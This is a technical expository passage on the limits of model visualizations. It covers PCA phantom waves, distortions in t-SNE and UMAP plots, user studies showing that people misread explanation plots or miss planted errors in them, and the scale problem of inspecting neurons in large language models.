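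Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the simulated curves generally differed from the predicted ones by less than the width of the plotted lines. The result doesn't depend on how the steps are distributed, as long as they average zero and spread over many more directions than there are steps.

They then compared this with real training, recording the roughly 25 million parameters of an image classifier, ResNet-50, over 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. Its PCA plots looked almost the same as a random walk's, apart from extra variation in the first direction, which suggests a steady drift. The network reached 71 per cent accuracy on new images, so its training was not random. Learning and noise can both produce the arc, so the arc is not evidence for either.

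### Checks for false waves

PCA can also produce waves from data that don't follow a random walk. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn described "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA finds in data that don't oscillate. He showed that they arise when data vary smoothly over time or space, or when the same pattern occurs with different delays. This is relevant to most plots of activations against an ordered property, including the twisting curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where interventions gave better evidence than the shape of the curve.

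Shinn also showed that testing on held-out data doesn't reveal these waves as artifacts, because new data that are equally smooth produce the same waves. A better check is to simulate a random walk with the same number of steps and step sizes, apply PCA and compare the plots. We can also repeat the analysis on half of the path. For a random walk, the first direction again shows half a wave, now squeezed into half the time, whereas a real cycle of 100 steps still takes 100 steps. A real cycle should also usually be visible in some of the original measurements without PCA.

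Another check is to add known reference points to the plot. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule. A model can memorize the rules in its training data, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new rules. The researchers recorded each model's outputs on 512 fixed sequences throughout training and applied PCA to all the models together. They then calculated the outputs of the two ideal solutions and marked them on the plot, but did not use them to choose the PCA directions.

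When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the path bent towards ridge regression before it turned towards memorization. The two plotted directions accounted for only 27.5 per cent of the variation, so the bend alone would be weak evidence. But distances calculated from all 8,192 outputs showed the same approach to ridge regression, and the models' error on new rules first fell and then rose. We can also compare the models' paths directly because they share one set of axes instead of each having its own PCA.

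### How t-SNE places points

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, matches neighbours instead of distances. It works in five steps:

1. For each point $x_i$, calculate a probability that each other point $x_j$ is its neighbour, using a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

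2. Adjust each $\sigma_i$ so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, and 30 is a common setting.
3. Make the probabilities symmetric by setting $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points.
4. Place the points in the plane and calculate similar probabilities $q_{ij}$ from their positions, with $1/(1 + \text{distance}^2)$ in place of the bell curve.
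5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch, $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

In the last step, the points in each pair both attract and repel each other. The attraction is stronger when $p_{ij}$ is large, so true neighbours move together. Software usually multiplies the attraction by a constant, such as 12, during the early iterations, which helps clusters form. UMAP, a popular method from 2018, works similarly but has stronger attraction, so its clusters are more compact.

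### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Suppose a point has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 2, and $2\sigma^2 = 1$. The squared distances are 1 and 4, so the probability of the nearer neighbour is

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.95$$

If we add 100 to both squared distances, the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor, and the probability is still 0.95. But the distances are now 10.05 and 10.20, which differ by only 1.5 per cent. Adding any constant to all squared distances leaves every $p_{ij}$ unchanged, so t-SNE draws the same plot.

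Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to show that a plot can't reveal how strongly the data are clustered. They measure clustering by the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. The score is close to 1 when clusters are widely separated and close to 0 when they are barely separated. If all distances are 1 within clusters and 2 between them, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers it to about 0.015.

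Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set divided into clusters, there is a second data set with a lower average silhouette score but exactly the same possible final t-SNE plots at every perplexity. The second score can be the original score multiplied by any factor between 0 and 1. They constructed such a data set for measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were far weaker than those in the original data, but the two t-SNE plots were practically indistinguishable.

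Each point's neighbours come in the same order of distance in the impostor as in the original, because adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't change which are smaller. So the plot can be right about which points are closer to each other and still be very misleading about how much closer they are.

The same trick also produces very different plots from almost identical data. Adding a huge constant to every squared distance in any two data sets of the same size makes the distances within each set almost equal. After rescaling, the two sets are nearly the same, but t-SNE still draws their original plots. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points and produced strikingly different plots by changing the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. They chose these changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary measurement error would alter a plot.

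Many people reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. When this was done in a test with two clusters in 100 dimensions, adding a constant did change the plots, but data with very different cluster strengths still gave similar ones. With UMAP, adding the constant moved the clusters, but the plots of the blood cells and the impostor were otherwise much alike. UMAP was also just as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points.

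If more than three points are all exactly the same distance from each other, the best t-SNE plot puts them all on a single dot. Li and Mossel's proof uses the fact that at most three points in a plane can be equidistant. When the original points are equidistant, the similarities $p_{ij}$ that t-SNE computes between them are all equal, and a plot can match these perfectly only if all its distances are equal too. With more than three points, that requires every distance to be zero.

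Li and Mossel extend this to random points on a sphere, with the same fixed $\sigma$ for every point. As the number of dimensions grows, the arrangement with the smallest mismatch puts nearly all the points in a tiny disc. Real software rarely finds this arrangement, because it usually stops at one that small moves can't improve. A perplexity of 30 also makes each $\sigma_i$ so small that slight differences between distances still matter. In experiments with 1,000 points and standard settings, they went up to 100,000 dimensions to see the final plot shrink.

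In another experiment, closer to what users encounter, they took 1,000 points from opposite ends of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE correctly drew two separate clusters, but when they coloured the points by a coordinate that varied within each end, the colours were thoroughly mixed. A plot can therefore separate clusters correctly even when the arrangement of points within each cluster is almost meaningless.

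### Hidden outliers and influential centres

t-SNE also pulls isolated points back towards the others. For each point, the probabilities $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is extremely far away, so the total attraction on it never falls below a fixed amount. The repulsion fades with distance in the plot. A point that is too far out therefore moves inwards.

Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large data sets, the gap between one point and the rest of a finished t-SNE plot is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, or about 3.3 if the rest is narrower than 1. This holds however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. They also plotted 5,050 records from a data set on financial fraud, 50 of which were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the others, but t-SNE mixed them in.

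Adding a point at the centre of the data can distort a t-SNE plot more than adding one far away. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, a point's squared distance to the centre of its cluster is about 2,000, while its squared distance to any other point in the cluster is about 4,000. So if the two clusters are fairly close together, the new point is the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others, and t-SNE pulls them towards it.

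They found the same contrast with 2,225 BBC news articles that a language model had turned into lists of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 central points halved the silhouette score of the plotted topics, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not harm the clusters. A single central point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could change UMAP's clusters considerably.

### How many dimensions do neighbours need?

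A better method than t-SNE couldn't prevent all of these failures, because some neighbourhoods don't fit in a plane. Suppose we want a plot in which neighbours are less than some distance $r$ apart and all other pairs are at least $r$ apart. This is impossible if a point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. Any two of the six would have to be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the central point, and six such angles don't fit into 360 degrees. The central point in the previous example has hundreds of such neighbours.

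Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how common such cases are. They treat the data as a graph, with a line between every two neighbours, and allow non-neighbours to be as close as $\alpha r$, so that $\alpha = 1$ is the rule above. Because they also allow spaces with unusual kinds of distance, they use doubling dimension. The doubling dimension of a space is the smallest whole number $d$ such that any ball can be covered by $2^d$ balls of half its radius. Covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, so the plane has doubling dimension 3.

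They prove that almost all graphs with $n$ points need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2 \log(8/\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = 1$, this is $(\log_2 n - 2)/6$, which exceeds 3 only when $n$ is greater than $2^{20}$, or about a million. For smaller data sets, the formula doesn't rule out a flat plot.

Because the formula has to hold in every kind of space, it is weak for any particular one. In the plane, similar reasoning applies to much smaller graphs. In almost all large graphs, any two points are either neighbours or have a neighbour in common, so no two points in the plot can be more than $2r$ apart. All the points then fit in a square with sides of $2r$, which we can cut into nine equal squares. Each small square has a diagonal of about $0.94r$, so all the points in it must be neighbours. One of these squares contains at least $n/9$ points. But Snoeck and colleagues show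 that a group of mutual neighbours in a typical graph has at most $2\sqrt{n}$ members, which is less than $n/9$ once $n$ is above 324.

They cite a stronger result from 1989. If $\alpha = 1$ and $n \geq 37$, all but a small fraction of graphs need at least $n/15$ ordinary dimensions. So a plane is not enough for most graphs with 37 points, and most graphs with 1,000 points need at least 67 dimensions.

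However, "almost all graphs" refers to graphs made by tossing a coin for every pair of points to decide whether they are neighbours. Each point then has about $n/2$ neighbours, and two points with a neighbour in common are no more likely than others to be neighbours. Analyses of real data typically give each point only 10 or 30 neighbours, and these are often neighbours of each other. For random graphs in which every point has exactly 10 neighbours, the general bound of Snoeck and colleagues rules out the plane only above about 52 million points.

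Clusters can make the problem easier too. If all the points in a cluster are neighbours and $\alpha = 1$, the bound depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. With clusters of equal size, it rules out the plane only above 1,024 clusters. But if non-neighbours have to be even slightly further apart than neighbours, the required dimension grows with the number of points again. Data along a closed loop fit in a plane however many points there are. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how much of the neighbourhood structure of real data a plane can preserve. Their theorems are a reason to measure the errors in a plot, but we can't use them to work out how large those errors are.

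### When the clusters are real

Several theorems support t-SNE. The best known, by Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), shows that if the data consist of round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE draws them as separate clusters. With enough dimensions, the centres of two clusters can be closer together than typical points within one cluster. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the required distance between centres grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, apart from a logarithmic factor, while typical distances within a cluster grow with the square root.

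Suppose two clusters in 4,096 dimensions have centres 30 standard deviations apart. Along the line through the centres, they are far from overlapping. But a typical distance is 90.5 within a cluster and 95.4 between clusters, so the silhouette score is only about 0.05. By that measure the data are barely clustered, yet a plot with two separate clusters would be correct. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores an amount added equally to all of them. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this may help filter out noise. Their impostors are therefore good evidence that t-SNE doesn't show how strong clusters are, but a low silhouette score doesn't prove that clusters are false.

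The proofs that t-SNE plots clustered data as clusters don't rule out a clustered plot of data without clusters. They also assume that the early attraction grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas software uses a constant. The proof by Arora, Hu and Kothari covers only the plot at the end of that early phase. In earlier experiments that Bergam and colleagues cite, t-SNE failed to separate clear clusters in some real data sets.

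De Bodt and colleagues accept that projections distort data, but defend them as a way of finding things to investigate. In their own work, such plots had revealed clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and incorrect labels. They add that clustering algorithms arguably distort data more, because they remove all gradual differences, yet attract less criticism. They compared six projection methods, including PHATE and Laplacian eigenmaps, on four data sets. These two methods suit gradual change because they follow chains of neighbours through the data.

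| Data | Variation in first two PCA directions | t-SNE and UMAP plots | Other plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs | 6.6% | many clusters by topic | PCA: a fuzzy cloud |
| 23,800 mouse brain cells | 49.1% | about a dozen cell families | PCA: three major classes of cells |
| 20,300 cells from growing brain tissue | 48.9% | separate clusters | PHATE and Laplacian eigenmaps: continuous development |
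| 3,450 human genomes | 5.8% | clusters by population | PCA: gradual transitions between continents |

A plot of the genomes can make human populations look more separate than they are, because a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. In the PCA plot, people with mixed ancestry from several continents do lie between the groups. But some groups that overlap in the first two PCA directions are separate in the third, so that plot can make populations look less separate than they are.

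De Bodt and colleagues give 20 recommendations for using such plots. They advise trying several methods, varying settings such as the perplexity, and colouring the points by other known properties, such as the date of collection. They warn against interpreting the distances between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots, and recommend leaving the numbers off the axes so that readers don't try to measure those distances. They also advise against using the two plotted coordinates for further calculations and say that any pattern needs an independent test.

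One such test for clusters uses only half of the points to make the plot. If two clusters appear, we draw a line through their centres in the original space and project the other half of the points onto it. The distribution of these points along the line has two separate humps if the clusters are real, but only one if they are random noise, because these points had no influence on the choice of line.

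### Measuring the distortion

The review scores its plots on local and global quality. Local quality is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest in the plot. A point that keeps four of them scores 40 per cent, while a random arrangement of 10,000 points would score only about 0.1 per cent. Global quality is the correlation between the original distances and the distances in the plot. t-SNE had the highest local quality across the four data sets, and PCA and multidimensional scaling had the highest global quality.

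Neither score is easy to judge on its own, because we usually don't know the best score a flat plot of the same data could achieve. The scores are also poor at detecting exaggerated clusters. Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change the order of the neighbours, so the local score is the same for the blood cells and the impostor, and so is the correlation between squared distances. To find out whether a plot exaggerates the gaps, we can compare the silhouette score calculated from the original distances with the one calculated from the plot.

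A single score also can't show where a plot is distorted. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distortion separately at each point. It fits a linear rule to the point and its neighbours that converts small movements in the original space into movements in the plot. Two numbers from this rule measure how much the plot stretches or shrinks the neighbourhood in the two directions that it keeps. If they are 3 and 0.5, a small circle in those directions becomes an ellipse six times as long as it is wide. Under this rule, movement perpendicular to both directions has no effect on the plot. The method assumes that the projection is smooth near each point, so its estimates are least reliable where t-SNE has placed close neighbours in different clusters.

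## Do people read these plots correctly?

A plot can be accurate and still mislead its reader. A doctor looking at the pneumonia model's asthma graph may find it easy to read and correctly predict that the model will give a patient with asthma a lower risk of dying. Yet she may not notice that sending patients home on that basis would be dangerous. Finding a plot easy to read, predicting the model's behaviour correctly and detecting its errors are different things, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

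### How much effort a curve takes

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) studied how much mental effort it takes to read the shape functions of generalized additive models (GAMs). The researchers recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five questions of a line-graph test correctly. The 144 plots came from three kinds of additive model trained on 20 real data sets. The researchers removed all context from the plots, and at least 12 people rated the mental effort of reading each one from 1 to 9.

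The best predictor of the ratings was the number of kinks, which here means peaks and valleys. It accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, or 86 per cent with a logarithm:

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377 \ln(1 + \text{kinks})$$

A curve with four kinks has a predicted effort of 3.9, and one with 50 has 7.1. The second kink adds 0.56, while the twelfth adds only 0.11. A related measure from psychology, the number of stretches between changes of trend, did almost as well, at 85.7 per cent.

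The formula is less accurate for individual choices than for averages. When people had to say which of two plots took more effort, its prediction matched their answer 75 per cent of the time, contradicted it 16 per cent of the time and was otherwise a tie.

All of these are opinions about effort. A preliminary analysis also found that more people misread values on plots with higher predicted effort. That is useful evidence about reading a curve, but nobody in the study had to judge whether a model was right.

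### Reading too much into a slice

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested what people conclude from several kinds of explanation. The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79 per cent reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. They imagined a home health system whose model predicts a high or low risk of disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

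Each participant saw four explanations. One was a decision surface, a slice in which two measurements vary and colour shows the predicted class. The others were a bar chart of each input's overall importance, a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and the model itself, which was either a formula or a decision tree.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could check one against the explanation, for example that raising a person's glucose to 135 would change the prediction. The other was about something the explanation leaves out, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer". For the decision surface, this second statement was that glucose and BMI are the most influential of the seven measurements. In the table, figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

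| Explanation | Correct about what it states | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance of each input | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that alters the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Random guessing would give 33 per cent in either column. People therefore read the decision surface very well, but most also drew a conclusion that it doesn't support. Participants who did well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second. For the importance chart and the model itself, participants who drew a wrong conclusion about missing information were more confident than those who recognised that it was missing, but for decision surfaces the difference wasn't statistically significant.

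Part of the result may come from people assuming, as they would in conversation, that they were shown glucose and BMI because those two measurements matter most. In fact, the software picked them at random from the measurements with some importance. So people may have understood the plot but misjudged why they were seeing it. A caption saying how the measurements were chosen might prevent the mistake, but the study didn't try one.

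### Synthetic images and real examples

To show what a unit in an image classifier responds to, researchers often generate a synthetic image by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The result is one input at which the activation is very high, whereas a tuning curve covers a range of inputs. A simpler alternative is to show the real photographs that activate the unit most.

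In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared real photographs with synthetic images as ways to show what a unit in a convolutional network (CNN) responds to. Ten people looked at reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92 per cent of the time with real photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images, so they made more than twice as many errors with synthetic images. Without references, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With real photographs, they also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident.

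A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage, and experts did no better than lay people. The percentages are probably close to the best people can do, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation, and most pairs would be harder to tell apart.

Supporters of synthetic images could reply that this task doesn't test the images' main strength. Photographs of dogs contain both eyes and faces, so they can't easily show which of the two a unit responds to, while a synthetic image might contain only the part that matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a plain square. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least.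 People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each of five groups for the main test. People who saw synthetic images were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw no references. Over the 18 trials each person completed, that is 12 correct answers instead of 11. People who saw real photographs did about as well, at 66 to 67 per cent, so the claimed advantage of synthetic images in showing causes didn't appear. Zimmermann and colleagues also replicated Borowski and colleagues' main finding online, using some of the same units.

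Both experiments used the same network, InceptionV1, and the same method of making synthetic images, so a better method could change the result. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) compared a newer method with the older one in a similar task with 191 people. But no group saw real photographs as references, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the newer images help more than photographs do.

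### Missing a spike at age 38

Predicting what a model does is of limited use in deciding whether to deploy it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists notice when something is wrong. Caruana, who worked on the asthma graph, was one of the researchers.

They first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six used the graphs of an additive model, and the other five used SHAP, a package that splits each prediction of an existing model into contributions from its inputs and can plot an input's contributions against its values. The models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a sharp spike in the predictions at age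 38.

Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, even though the team counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that three employment categories were duplicates, and three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education. But ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit current data. On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

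Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each had access to a tutorial and was later asked to explain the axes of the plots. Only 1.9 per cent described the vertical axis of the one-input plots accurately, and another 7.5 per cent described it partly accurately. Many thought it showed the model's prediction or the correct answer. In the loan example, someone who thought this might read the height of 0.9 for debt as a 90 per cent chance of default, when it means that debt adds 0.9 to the log odds.

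About half the participants saw charts in which the team had rearranged the inputs' names so that the least important inputs seemed the most important. The team changed the charts that ranked the inputs and those that explained single predictions, but not the one-input curves. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all survey participants rated the model favourably for deployment. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

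This is good evidence that people can miss a visible error, but the study had no group without plots, so we can't tell whether the plots made people more trusting or whether people would have missed even more problems without them. The additive model did better than SHAP on reading accuracy, confidence in understanding and mental workload. Its users were also more sceptical of the model when they saw manipulated charts, but no more reluctant to deploy it.

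### What experienced users find hard

Seeing an interaction takes more than one curve and can be difficult even for experts. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that adds one input at a time. For a winter weekend in the bike-rental data, the tool first plots the average prediction for each hour over all rows. It then draws a second curve from rows with similar days of the week and a third from rows that are also similar in season.

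Five machine-learning experts learned to use the tool on the bike data, then worked with health data on their own while thinking aloud. All of them quickly understood the first step, but some needed help once the tool added more inputs.

All five struggled with a view that separates an input's own effect from its interactions. A dotted line shows the previous curve moved up or down by the new input's average effect, and the shaded gap between that line and the new curve shows the interaction. The reader therefore has to judge the vertical distance between two curves, which Cleveland and McGill found people do badly. That may explain some of the difficulty, but readers also have to understand what the dotted line represents. Three of the five eventually felt they understood the view.

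The same five people gave the tool a usability score of 82 out of 100, which Kleinau and colleagues call excellent. Someone who saw only this score wouldn't know that one view had confused all five. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study is more useful for finding problems in a design than for showing that the design works.

### When is a model "understandable"?

The six studies with results measured different things:

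| Study | Ease of reading | Prediction of the model's behaviour | Detection of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruschel and colleagues | ratings of effort | reading values from curves, as practice | not tested |
| Xuan and colleagues | ratings of ease | effect of changing an input | not tested |
| Borowski and colleagues | speed and confidence | which photograph activates a unit | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | speed and confidence | effect of covering part of a photograph | not tested |
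| Kaur and colleagues | reading questions and ratings of workload | not tested | planted problems in the data |
| Kleinau and colleagues | ratings of usability | tasks with the tool, but no reported scores | not tested |

Someone who correctly reads the curve for an exact slice or an additive model can also work out how the model responds to a change in the plotted input. But a correct reading of a PDP can still lead to wrong predictions for individual cases, as it would for both flats in the rent example.

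People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily catch its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which people found it easier to predict the output of models with few inputs but were no more or less willing to follow them. Showing people too much of a model's workings could even make them follow it when it was wrong, apparently because the information overloaded them.

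A claim that a plot makes a model "understandable" means little until we know what people could do with the plot and without it. Ratings of how much effort a plot takes to read are a reasonable basis for choosing between two curves that show the same thing, but they are almost no help to an insurance regulator, who needs to know whether the plots would reveal an unfair or faulty model. No one in these experiments was asked to interpret a t-SNE plot, a tuning curve or a loss surface, so we can't use the percentages to judge how well people read those.

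### Do better designs help?

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues compared showing one reference image with showing nine, and also tried adding images that activate the unit least. Both changes tended to improve people's predictions, especially with real photographs. With a single image, people were right only 73 per cent of the time for photographs and 65 per cent for synthetic images.

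Zimmermann and colleagues also showed one group a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, hoping to combine the strengths of both. Another group saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that affected the unit most. Neither group did noticeably better than people who saw ordinary photographs.

People often suggest showing how much data lies behind each part of a curve. FINCH does this with a strip below the plot that is brighter where there are more rows. It can also add a band for the spread of the predictions and a dotted line for the correct values in the data. Three of the five experts used the band and the dotted line to check their results, and the group generally liked these features. But one person mistook the band for the model's uncertainty about a single prediction, when it shows how much predictions vary around their average. Kleinau and colleagues collected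 opinions about these features but didn't test whether people found more errors with them.

The spike at 38 shows why it matters what is added to a plot. A density strip would probably make the spike look suspicious, because an unusual number of people would have exactly that age. A line for the correct values wouldn't help, since the altered data have the same spike. It would only show that the model had learned the data well.

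FINCH also uses only real rows of data, which avoids the impossible combinations in a PDP. However, like other plots of average outputs, its curves mix the effects of inputs that vary together. For example, Kleinau and colleagues note that their curve for ticket class on the Titanic may include other advantages that first-class passengers had. A reader who took the curve as the effect of the ticket alone would be wrong, even if the plot were clearly designed.

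ICE lines show information that an average hides, but people may not notice it or use it correctly. A direct test would give one group a PDP and another group the same PDP with ICE lines, then ask both to predict how the output changes for particular rows. SHAP's one-input plots also show individual rows, as dots. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people read SHAP's plots less accurately than the additive model's plots, but the two tools differed in too many ways to conclude that the dots were the cause.

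A general written introduction isn't enough, since most people in that survey still couldn't explain the axes after the tutorials. Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing an explanation's limits would work either, because there are too many. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a decision surface and a chart of all the inputs' importance. This pairing would answer the question that most of their participants got wrong, but they haven't tested whether it prevents other mistakes.

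Kruschel and colleagues propose using their formula during development to choose models whose curves take less effort to read. This could make errors harder to find. On a curve with one kink, a spike like the one at 38 adds a peak and a valley, which raises the predicted effort from 2.7 to 3.6. A developer who smoothed the spike away would make the plot easier to read but lose the clearest sign that something was wrong with the data.

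## How much of a model with billions of parameters can anyone look at?

The additive pneumonia model had 56 graphs, so a doctor could look at all of them in an afternoon. GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four GPT-2 models, has 48 layers, each with 6,400 hidden units, which researchers usually call neurons. Looking at one plot for each of the 307,200 neurons would be tedious but possible. At ten seconds per plot, it would take about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work.

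A separate plot for each neuron can miss what two neurons do together, just as the PDPs for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can both be flat when the function is $x_1 x_2$. A model with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 47 billion for GPT-2 XL. The table assumes ten seconds for each item and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| What we look at | Number | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 5 months |
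| Features in a dictionary of ten million | 10,000,000 | 14 years |
| Parameters of GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 2,100 years |
| Pairs of neurons in GPT-2 XL | 47 billion | 66,000 years |

Most pairs of neurons probably have little to do with each other, so nobody would look at every pair. But the weights of two neurons aren't enough to decide whether to skip them, because the neurons can affect each other through many layers in between.

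### What a sample misses

A random sample of 500 neurons is enough to estimate the percentage with a given property to within about 4 points, but it is much less useful for finding rare neurons. The line-break study of Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on ten features from a dictionary of ten million. If GPT-2 XL had ten neurons with a comparable role, a sample of 500 would include one of them less than 2 per cent of the time. If every neuron in the sample were harmless, we could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1,800 of the network's neurons were harmful. The same sample contains one in 380,000 of the network's pairs of neurons.

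Published plots are usually chosen because they are striking, which makes them even less representative. Suppose that for one neuron in a thousand, the ten inputs that activate it most strongly look alike by chance. GPT-2 XL would then produce about 300 convincing plots even if none of its neurons had a clear meaning. A striking plot can be excellent evidence about one neuron, especially if an intervention confirms it, but we can't use it to estimate how many other neurons are like that one.

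### Maps of a whole layer

Another way to reduce the amount of looking is to put many activations into one picture, as OpenAI and researchers at Google did in 2019 with activation atlases. They ran a large collection of photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at one position in each photograph. Each list of activations is the network's representation of one patch of an image. The researchers used a nonlinear projection to place hundreds of thousands of these lists in a plane, which they divided into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and generated an image that pushes the layer towards that average. The atlas shows these images in the grid, where similar activations are usually close together.

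With 300,000 patches and a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each image represents 750 patches on average. Their average activation may not resemble that of any single patch. If half the patches in a cell have activations of (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1), the image shows what (0.5, 0.5) looks like, a mixture that occurs in no photograph. The projection also determines which patches share a cell, so the distortions of t-SNE and UMAP affect the images. Someone can also build extra circuits into a network to mislead viewers by making its synthetic images show arbitrary patterns.

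The researchers also made an atlas of how the network tells frying pans from woks. Most of the differences it showed were unsurprising, such as woks being rounder and deeper, but the network also counted noodles as evidence for a wok. When the team tested this by adding noodles to the corner of an image, the classifier got it wrong 45 per cent of the time. Other attacks, which people designed to overload particular detectors, worked up to 93 per cent of the time.

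The noodle test is good evidence because the atlas led to a prediction about altered photographs that could easily have been false. But it supports only one small part of the map. The rest could contain many equally strange associations that nobody thought to test, or images that look meaningful but have no such effect.

### Maps of dictionary features

On a map of dictionary features, each dot is a feature instead of a patch of an image. Software calculates which features have similar directions and projects those directions onto a plane, usually with UMAP. A language model writes a short label for each dot. In 2024 Anthropic published such maps for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the neighbours of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge included features for Alcatraz and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake.

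A full-HD screen has about two million pixels, so a map of ten million features has about five features for every pixel. People therefore use such maps mainly as an index. They search the labels for a word, open the features near the match and read the texts on which each one is most active. To explain a single answer, researchers can ignore most of the features, because only a small fraction are active on any one prompt. They draw a diagram of the features that affect the answer most, which keeps the work manageable but covers only that prompt.

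The map also depends on the dictionary. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from 2026, reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that simpler methods generally did at least as well as the maps on practical tasks such as lie detection. Training a dictionary on a transformer whose parameters are still random is a useful control, because the scores commonly used to grade whole dictionaries often don't show whether the features reflect what the model learned or structure that was already in the text.

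*Neuron Persona Library* maps the 442,368 neurons in a language model by their effects. The study pushed each neuron up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model answered that it was someone or something other than an AI. On the map, each square is a layer and each dot is a neuron, coloured by the kind of reply. The test covers every neuron, but only one at a time and with only one question. Testing every pair in the same way would require about 390 billion replies.

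### Meanings that change with the data

A neuron's label usually comes from the inputs that activate it most, so it depends on which inputs someone looked at. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors called this an "interpretability illusion". They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and compared the sentences that activated its neurons most in several collections of text, including Wikipedia and a set of books. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often seemed to share a simple theme, but its top sentences in another collection seemed to share a different one.

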